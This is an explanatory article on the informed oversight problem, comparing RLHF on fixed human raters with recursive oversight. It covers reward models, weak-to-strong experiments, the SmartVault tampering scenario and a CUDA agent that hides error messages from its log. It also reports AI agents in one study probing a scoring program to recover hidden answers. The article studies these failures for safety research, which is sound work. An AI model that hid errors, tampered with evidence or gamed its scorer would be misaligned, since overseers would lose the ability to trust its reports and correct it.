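# Overseeing a model that knows more than its human rater: direct feedback training compared with recursive oversight

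## Human ratings, reward models and the informed overseer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of what the models produce. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, no one has written a program that reliably tells a helpful letter from an unhelpful one. Developers therefore collect people's preferences as a proxy for the objective they cannot define, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely go through this training.

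The method depends on people noticing what is good or bad about an output. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, use *overseer* for whoever or whatever evaluates a model's outputs and so determines its reward. A *rater* is a human overseer who scores or compares outputs. Training can go wrong when the model has information about an output that the rater lacks. A program may fail under conditions the rater never tries, or a summary may leave out the page that mattered most. If such outputs look good, they earn high ratings, and training makes them more common. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano precisely formulated the question of what an overseer would have to know to prevent this, and called it the informed oversight problem.

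### How ratings become a reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the three stages of the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and then optimise the first model against those predictions. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model trained to continue internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting *policy*, the usual term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

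Next came the comparisons. The policy produced several responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. From a dataset of some 33,000 prompts the team then fitted a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Fitting means choosing the network's parameters θ to minimise

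$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\Big(\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

where y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the one the rater ranked lower, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula treats the gap between two rewards as the log odds that a rater will prefer the first response. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88%. The rater's choice is the only target here. Whether the preferred response was in fact better appears nowhere in the loss.

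In the last stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward answers that score well. Leaving aside a term that preserves the model's general language skills, the algorithm maximises

$$E\Big(r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π^SFT is the same for the starting policy. The subtracted part, known as the KL penalty, grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point, and β sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the policy from optimising too hard against a reward model that is only approximately right. The penalty holds the policy back, but it adds no information about which responses deserve a high score. The 31,000 prompts of this stage carried no human labels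 at all. The reward model stands in for the raters on each answer, and so extends their habits of judgement, good and bad, to text that no rater has read.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to a similar degree. Ratings are therefore a good training signal for much of what people want from a language model.

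Developers now repeat the pipeline, collecting new preference data and training new reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators for Meta's chat models wrote a prompt and chose between two sampled responses, and that the comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Some developers drop the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes. They train the policy on the comparisons themselves, and the policy's log-probability ratio against a reference model serves as the reward. The signal still comes from the rater. Others have a language model make the comparisons, which is cheaper to scale but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, can pass on that model's biases. The language model is then the overseer, and one has to ask whether it has the facts that bear on the output, just as one did with the human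 rater.

### What the rater sees

A rater typically sees the prompt, two or more finished responses and some written guidelines, but not the computation that produced the responses. The InstructGPT contractors also did not know what the prompts were for. Customers had written most of them, and the contractors had to infer from the text what each customer wanted, which Ouyang and colleagues concede they could get wrong. At one point the team also asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how somebody would later use the text.

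The policy lacks those facts too. The information it does have is harder to get at. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, but they saw no way to infer the beliefs of a black box, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks where the input contains all the facts the answer needs, such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A careful rater can check each statement in such an answer against the input, so the improvement is weaker evidence about claims that a rater cannot check.

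This process records little about each judgment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists what an analyst usually finds: the prompt, the candidate responses, a label for the preferred one and often a timestamp. Direct measures of the rater's state are usually missing. An analyst could not tell from such a record whether a rater worked through a proof or liked the look of it.

A survey that shares its title with the textbook above, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes the standard statistical view that these labels are partial observations of an underlying utility function. A common simplification attributes disagreement between raters to noise around a stable preference. Adding raters averages out that noise but does not recover a fact that all of them missed. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this figure measures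 only consistency, since two raters who overlook the same bug also agree.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more recent example of how much one such fact can matter. A non-technical chief executive supervises a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming work on its own. The agent proposes to restructure the login module. It then inspects the code, which the executive cannot do, and finds that the change will expose a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations run in an unlucky order. Some logins will fail under heavy traffic, and the executive will find out from user complaints after approving the proposal.

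### The informed oversight problem

In Christiano's statement of the problem, an agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B sees both and gives a score B(x, y), its estimate of the output's true value U(x, y). Training pushes A toward outputs with high scores. B wants to score outputs so that A does best by honestly trying to maximise U. In RLHF, A is the policy and B is the rater, extended by the reward model.

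Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, states the condition under which this works. B's score must be an *efficient* estimate of U relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict which way the estimate is wrong. A short calculation shows why B meets the condition by knowing everything A knows. Write I_A for A's information about x and y, and I_B for B's, and suppose that B reports the expected value of U given I_B. If I_B contains all of I_A, the law of iterated expectations gives

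$$E\big(B(x,y) \mid I_A\big) = E\big(E(U(x,y) \mid I_B) \mid I_A\big) = E\big(U(x,y) \mid I_A\big)$$

The left side is the score A expects for y given its information, and the right side is the value A expects. The two are equal for every y, so the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value, and A would choose the same output whether it was trying to please B or to do the job well. The argument establishes only that A makes a good-faith effort, since A may still be wrong about U. It also assumes that B reasons soundly from the same starting beliefs as A and reports its estimates honestly.

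Now suppose A notices something that B has not. I_B no longer contains I_A, so the second equality can fail, and given what A knows, an output's expected score can be higher or lower than its expected value. Some outputs will then be worth less than they score, and training on the score favours them whenever they score higher than honest work.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) credit Christiano with the point that an overseer needs more than greater intelligence than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Christiano's example is plagiarism by a system that learns to write novels from a collection of existing ones. The human overseer may be much more intelligent than the system and able to judge whether a story is good. But the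 system might take an existing novel and reword it by some simple scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. Anyone who compared the two books would spot the copying, but the overseer doesn't know which book to compare.

As an invented example, suppose honest effort produces an original story worth 6, while a reworded classic reads like a 9 but is worth 0 because it is copied. An overseer who cannot trace sources, and who assumes a 10% chance that any story is copied, scores the original at 5.4 and the copy at 8.1, so training favours the copy. Being more suspicious of every story does not help much. If the overseer assumes a 50% chance instead, the scores fall to 3 and 4.5, and the copy still scores higher. An overseer who knew where each story came from would have given 6 and 0.

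### Three ways to be a better overseer

People easily confuse three things they might want from an overseer: more ability than the agent, more information in general, and knowledge of what the agent knows about the output being evaluated.

Greater ability helps with many errors, but in some cases no realistic amount of it is enough. One of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which any computer can evaluate quickly but nobody knows how to invert. Suppose B values strings that are SHA-256 hashes of text beginning with 111. A picks such a text, computes its hash and gives the hash to B. Even if B is much smarter than A, B has no practical way to tell that string from a random one, because B would have to invert the function.

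General information has a similar weakness, because it may not include what the overseer needs to judge a particular output. A critic who has read ten thousand novels will catch more plagiarists than one who has read a hundred, but will still miss a copy of a book they have not read. Even with a complete library, the critic would still have to find the book that was copied. The senior engineer who knows far more about software than the coding agent, but has not opened this login module, would approve the same faulty proposal as the chief executive.

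In each of these cases, a small, specific piece of knowledge is enough to judge the output: the text that A fed into the function, the title of the copied novel, or the line with the race condition. With the text, B can run the function once and compare the results. An ordinary reader who knows the title can do the critic's job. An overseer that is generally weaker than the agent can therefore be well informed about a particular output, while a generally stronger overseer may lack the information it needs.

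A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines informed oversight as knowing everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and correctly endorsing the output in light of that knowledge. Correct endorsement matters because an overseer can have all the facts and still judge badly. "Knew" covers any information contained in the system, including habits left by training that the system could not put into words but that researchers might detect from its internal activations. It excludes harm the system had no inkling of, as when a newly designed compound turns out to have destructive properties that nobody foresaw. No overseer could learn of such harm from the system, so preventing it takes other precautions. The paper leaves open whether present methods are adequate, with possibilities ranging from RLHF being largely sufficient to oversight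 of superhuman systems being impossible.

One remedy is to make the agent disclose what it knows. Christiano suggested that A produce a report along with each output, which for a story might list the works it draws on. Taylor and colleagues point out two difficulties. The report has to stay informative even when the information would lower A's score, and nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose plagiarism, messages hidden in a picture, and offences no one has thought of. A list of sources can prove that a story borrows from a book, but B can't tell from the list whether anything was left out. Letting B inspect A's thought process would remove the need for a candid report, but, as jessicat observes, B would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built.

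Christiano assumed that B is stronger than A, and even then regarded the problem as unsolved. That assumption fits *recursive oversight*, a family of schemes that split an evaluation into easier parts and use models to help judge them. The process repeats as the models improve, so that the overseer is meant to become more capable along with the agent. The family includes iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists informed oversight among the problems closest to its own.

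Training directly on human ratings drops the assumption. In an ordinary RLHF pipeline, B is a person with a prompt, some finished responses and limited time, and nothing in the procedure makes that person more capable as the policy improves.

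## Why the problem is harder when the rater stays the same

A rater who stays the same while the policy improves is a *fixed overseer*. Early on this may not matter. A weak policy knows little that the rater doesn't, and InstructGPT improved a good deal under this kind of supervision. The argument that trouble comes later has five premises:

1. The policy comes to know things about its outputs that the rater does not know.
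2. Some wrong outputs therefore earn high ratings.
3. Training searches for high ratings, so the errors that survive gather where the rater is weakest.
4. The rater's ability does not rise with the policy's.
5. The ratings themselves cannot show that this is happening.

If all five hold, then past some point, more training on the same person's ratings makes outputs more convincing without making them better, and may make them worse.

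### Support for the premises

The *knowledge gap* is the set of facts that bear on an output's quality and that the model can use but the overseer cannot. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes his emails. A system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far better than he does which wording gets a reply. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time. A language model was right 80% of the time when it learned from correct labels, but less often when the researchers prompted it with the annotators' labels instead.

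A knowledge gap does harm only if the missing fact would change the rating. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The AI must have represented the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the person sees a safe diamond and approves. Researchers call this partial observability.

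Training then affects some errors more than others. When the rater notices a mistake, the score drops and the policy learns to make that kind of mistake less often. A mistake the rater misses doesn't lower the score, and it raises the score if it makes the output more attractive. Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes, of which the rater catches 70. If training removes 60 of those 70 and none of the others, 40 mistakes remain, and the rater misses 30 of them. The policy makes far fewer mistakes, but the share that the rater misses has risen from 30% to 75%. This can happen without any intent to fool the rater, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that exploit the rater's blind spots. Researchers disagree about what experiments show on how often ordinary RLHF goes further and teaches models to mislead people.

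A model's growing abilities would be less of a problem if the rater improved at the same pace. Christiano explains to Filan that in the recursive schemes, people train a model only while they and their AI assistants are together at least as smart as that model. An unaided rater meets this condition only until the model overtakes them. Raters do gain experience, and developers can hire specialists, but nothing ensures that these gains keep pace with the model's progress.

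A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether outputs have become better or only more persuasive, because approval rises in both cases. Consistent ratings can also be wrong. The annotators in the blog experiment gave perfectly consistent labels and still got 40% of the pairs wrong. A developer with other evidence, such as planted errors or an expert audit, can often tell whether the outputs have improved, but that evidence is unavailable on tasks where nobody knows the right answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that on such tasks an inadequate training method may give no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically. Their example is a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people would not notice.

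### How a less accurate policy wins

An invented example puts the premises together. Two policies answer hard questions, and a rater approves or rejects each answer. Say that a policy is right with probability p, and that the rater approves its right answers with probability a and its wrong ones with probability q. Its mean approval is then

$$pa + (1-p)q$$

| Policy | Right answers (p) | Approval of right answers (a) | Approval of wrong answers (q) | Mean approval |
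|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Persuasive | 35% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Persuasive, rater has help | 35% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.51 |

The persuasive policy is wrong more often, but the rater cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Training on approval therefore selects this policy, and approval rises from 54% to 90% while accuracy falls by five percentage points.

Suppose the rater gets help, perhaps from an assistant that points out errors, and this cuts q, the approval rate for the persuasive policy's wrong answers, from 0.9 to 0.3. The persuasive policy's score then drops to 0.51, below the honest policy's 0.54. The two policies tie when 0.315 + 0.65q = 0.54, or when q is about 0.35. Lowering q only to 0.5 would make the rater much better at rejecting wrong answers but still leave the persuasive policy ahead, at 0.64.

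A wrong output that the overseer accepts as right is a *false positive*. The false positive rate depends on the policy as well as the rater. In the example, the same unaided person has a rate of 30% with the honest policy and 90% with the persuasive one. A developer who measured the rate on the honest policy before training would predict a score of 0.51 for the persuasive policy and expect training to select against it. To get a useful measurement, the developer has to use outputs from the policy being trained and repeat the measurement as that policy changes.

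Under the formula, one more percentage point of right answers raises mean approval by a − q points, which is 0.6 for the honest policy and zero for the persuasive one. A policy that got every question wrong in the same persuasive style would therefore also score 0.90. The arithmetic cannot show that such a policy exists or that training would produce it. Three objections suggest that the premises fail in practice or that developers can get around them.

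### Checking can be easier than producing

People can often judge work that they could not have done themselves. A diner, for example, can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it. RLHF relies on this. Christiano told Filan that the method's basic assumption is that a person can say which of two behaviours is better, which demands less than being able to produce the better one. Where this assumption holds, a fixed rater can train a policy well beyond the rater's own ability to do the task, so human ratings do not limit a model to human performance.

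However, the checker does not have an advantage on every output. jessicat gives the counterexample of a partly filled Sudoku. A wrong digit may not break any rule yet, so the checker may have to solve the rest of the puzzle to find out whether the digits so far are correct. Much useful work is similarly hard to check. An early design decision in a software project can meet every visible standard and still make the finished product impossible. Christiano's example is an infrastructure bill, where the hard part is predicting which of two drafts would do more good. The person wants the AI's help because they cannot make that comparison themselves.

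The difficulty also depends on what the rater is checking for. A programmer can check a reported bug by looking at the line the model names, but has no single place to look if the model reports that a million lines of code contain nothing dangerous.

A cautious rater who approves only what they fully understand will reject outputs that are good for reasons they cannot follow, and those outputs are a large part of what a more capable model has to offer. The rater must also notice when they have not understood something, which is hard when the video from the tampered camera looks ordinary. Being equally stricter about every output would not change which one scores higher. If the rater in the worked example halved every approval rate, the scores would be 0.27 and 0.45, in the same order as before.

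### Rewarding results

A rater who cannot follow the reasoning behind an action may still be able to see how it turned out, just as someone can see who won a chess game without understanding the moves. Christiano describes several ways he could rate the email assistant. He could rate each email as it is written, wait for the friend's reply and rate the whole exchange, or look back after three years and judge how much the assistant had contributed to the friendship. The longer he waits, the less he depends on foresight and the smaller the AI's advantage over him as a judge. But a longer wait also gives the AI's actions more opportunity to influence the evidence he will use. After three years, he might rate the assistant highly because it helped build a good friendship or because it shaped what he believes about the friendship.

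The SmartVault has this weakness even though its raters already judge (predicted) results. They assess only the video, not the plan, and tampering with the camera is one way to get a good video. More cameras watching each other would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on them. The extra sensors may stop working against more sophisticated plans, and having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it would be dangerous.

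In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on a research problem and let them submit predictions to a remote program, which scored the predictions against hidden correct answers. Some agents worked out the hidden answers to the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task that required judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead of using the intended methods. The researchers had predicted none of this. They had an exact, automatic measure of results on a narrow task, which is more than most raters will ever have.

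Results work best as a signal when they arrive soon, are hard to fake and cannot be disastrous. Christiano says that if no single decision can do much damage and the reward captures what people care about, developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes. This works for a mistake like a bad email. But a system that turns destructive once in a quadrillion decisions could pass almost any review of its results, and that one failure might leave nobody able to retrain it.

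### Whether honesty carries over to harder questions

The third objection is that, although raters cannot judge everything, they may not need to. Developers could train a model to answer honestly where people can check its answers and rely on it to stay honest where they cannot, since honesty might be the simplest behavior that fits the training data.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* examines this hope in the SmartVault. Suppose engineers add a *reporter*, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can draw on everything the prediction model has worked out. They train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure what happened. At least two quite different reporters would do well. The *direct translator* expresses the prediction model's inferences in human terms. For example, if the model tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds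 the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the list of actions to compute what a person would conclude.

In the simple scenarios people are right, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss. Once the vault's AI finds a plan that fools people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even one training scenario, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake. Similarly, the reward model that best fits its training data is one that accurately models the rater, errors included.

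Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the direct translator is a more natural solution than the simulator, because the prediction model already represents what is happening in the scene. They do not claim that training would produce the simulator, but they apply a worst-case standard, under which a training strategy fails if they can describe a coherent situation where it goes wrong. Finding out what will probably happen requires experiments.

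### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to run such experiments without waiting for superhuman models. The OpenAI team replaced the human rater with a small language model and the future AI with a larger one. They trained the small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, mistakes and all. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the ceiling. The measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

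$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The median recovery was about 25% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. These results support the objection that a capable model can learn what the supervisor intended without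 copying all of its mistakes.

The results were much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, predicting human preferences between chatbot responses, where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, using the correct answers instead of the supervisor's labels to choose when to stop training recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap, which is one measure of what is lost when only the supervisor's judgements are available. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

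They also name two ways in which their set-up may be too easy. First, large models have read a great deal of human writing and probably represent human judgement well, so they may imitate a human's errors more readily than a small model's. Second, their training text already contains people doing these tasks competently, which will not be true of abilities that no person has. The experiments also stop at the reward model, and no policy then searches for outputs that score well with it. The errors come from a fixed set of examples, so the experiments do not test the premise that training concentrates errors in the rater's blind spots.

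### What later experiments found

Later work has clarified when strong models outperform the weak models that supervise them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that pretraining is necessary, because without it noise traps the strong model and it learns nothing useful from the weak one. This fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. In the statistical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), plain training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

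Several groups try to keep the supervisor's errors from reaching the student. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and use the model's own labels for those questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them. That agrees with the worked example, where the rater's average accuracy mattered less than which errors reached the student.

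Wen, Ankner and colleagues use no supervisor. Their algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This worked as well as training on correct answers in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness. It also did so on the blog posts, where it did far better than the annotators. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, it did no better than chance.

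The prominent concept may also be the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions with known answers. In one test, they gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points, and no method was reliable across the study's challenges. A method that follows the character's opinion instead of the mathematics behaves somewhat like the human simulator, although here the prompt stated the opinion, so the model did not have to work it out. The study did not test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model.

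Moving from questions people can judge to questions they cannot is a change of distribution, and later evidence on such changes counts against the objection. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the student often did worse than its supervisor when the distribution changed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. Their remedy, which keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, improved transfer in many cases. Even so, one student that beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the original data and by 4.69 on a second collection fell 2.61 points below it on a third. All three collections were about helpfulness, and the step from checkable to uncheckable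 questions could be a much larger change.

The highest score comes from AI agents run by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data. The student model in these experiments had only four billion parameters. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the model improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

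The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that held the correct answers. They recovered almost all of the gap, which shows that the knowledge was in the student and that some training method could bring it out. But they found that method using a score that nobody could compute for a task beyond human judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses what this means for handing alignment research to AI.

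## What ratings reward when the rater misses part of the facts

The weak-to-strong experiments stopped at the reward model, so they did not show what a policy does once it is optimized to produce outputs that such a model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) answers this mathematically for a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what the AI did. Such raters are common. When the paper appeared, for example, ChatGPT users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings.

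### Judging by the log

Take an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Let s stand for the full record of what happened, state by state. The *return* G(s) is what that record is worth to the rater, and it adds up the rewards of the individual states. The true value of a policy π is its average return:

$$J(\pi) = E_{s \sim \pi}\big[G(s)\big]$$

A rater who saw whole records would usually prefer the one with the higher return, with probabilities given by the logistic formula in the reward model's loss. Enough comparisons would then determine G up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

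In the model of Lang and colleagues, however, the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and different records can leave the same log. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what really happened given the log o. (This B is a probability, unlike the B that stood for Christiano's overseer.) The rater then values the log at the average return under that belief, so the record s appears to be worth

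$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

The developer runs standard RLHF and treats each choice as a verdict on the full record. But the choices depend only on differences in apparent return, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, again up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent value:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = E_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

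A policy can score well on J_obs by making the rater believe that good things happened, but it scores well on J only if they did happen. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which drops the separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same rater choices.

### An agent that can hide its errors

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth -5. The agent can also add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. The rater dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth -6. A successful installation appears in the log with or without the instruction. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped after the driver or hid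 a failure.

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that logs its errors earns 11 when the installation works and −4 when it fails, an average of 3.5. An agent that hides them earns 11 or −5, an average of 3. But the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean an outcome worth 1 or one worth −5, so the rater values it at −2, higher than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to average 4.5, and training selects it.

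Now suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, but the rater would judge this very poorly because the log is silent.

| Situation | Policy | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| | Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
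| | Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| | Install CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the suspicious rater, training selects an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that the agent is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues ran standard RLHF on a simulated rater with these numbers, and in both situations it produced the policy with the highest apparent value.

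### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To define what goes wrong, the paper measures how far the rater overestimates or underestimates each record:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A policy's overestimation error and underestimation error are averages over everything it does. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than a reference policy's. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The agent that hides its errors has an overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for the agent that logs them.

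A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. It gives up true value to make a good impression. Giving the rater information is normally welcome, and it becomes a failure only when the policy loses more true value than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and uses all of it on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In the table, the suspicious rater's underestimation error is 5.4 for the agent that stops and zero for the agent that attempts the installation, but the agent that attempts the installation has a true value 3.5 lower.

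The paper's central theorem connects these failures to RLHF. Suppose that a given state always produces the same observation, that the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, and that the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly the best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy.

The proof is short. For any record, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's records gives

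$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best to the rater raises the apparent return, J_obs, and lowers the true return, J, so J_obs − J grows. This difference equals the rater's overestimation minus their underestimation, so the rater must be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both.

The theorem describes an ideal limit, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, and it does not give the size of the loss. It also assumes that the rater weighs possibilities correctly and chooses with a particular kind of noise. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not do this, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The model also excludes the important case where the agent tells the rater how things went, because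 the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment. It therefore does not cover an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely reports gains, which would need further analysis.

A policy that the rater overestimates can still be a good one. In one of the paper's examples, training selects such a policy, and it is the best available. In another, the rater underestimates the selected policy, even though a better one was available.

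### Why suspicion is not enough

At even odds of success, a more suspicious rater would solve the problem, because logging errors looks better than hiding them once the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. But when the chance of success is above zero and below one third, stopping is the best policy, and no level of suspicion makes training select it. An agent that hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same silent log as an agent that stops, so hiding looks better than stopping however the rater interprets silence.

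Correcting the rater's beliefs may not solve the problem, because in some cases standard RLHF will not favour the best action however the rater answers. Lang and colleagues construct such a case with three actions. The best action usually produces an outcome that the rater cannot distinguish from a worse one, but occasionally produces a different outcome that the rater can recognise. If the rater prefers the ambiguous outcome, training selects an inferior action that always produces it. If the rater prefers the other outcome, training selects the action that leads directly to it.

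The gap disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and hides its failures would read every silent log as a failure, and would judge hiding errors to be worth exactly 3. Such a rater could give accurate average ratings without looking at any logs, by calculating how well the policy does. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic.

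### What ratings leave undetermined

Standard RLHF mistakenly treats the rater as having seen everything. A developer who knew exactly what the rater saw and believed could avoid this mistake by treating each rating as information about what the rater believed had happened, then trying to infer the true return G.

This sometimes works and sometimes cannot. A different return function produces exactly the same choices if it has the form

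$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. It must average to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation, and it must itself come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of data from this rater can settle which candidate is right.

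In the CUDA example, the ratings fit more than one set of values for the outcomes. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely. Success is worth 10 in either case, but the ratings would be identical if it were worth 110 with error messages off and −90 with them on, because the average is still 10. A developer who inferred those values from the ratings would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

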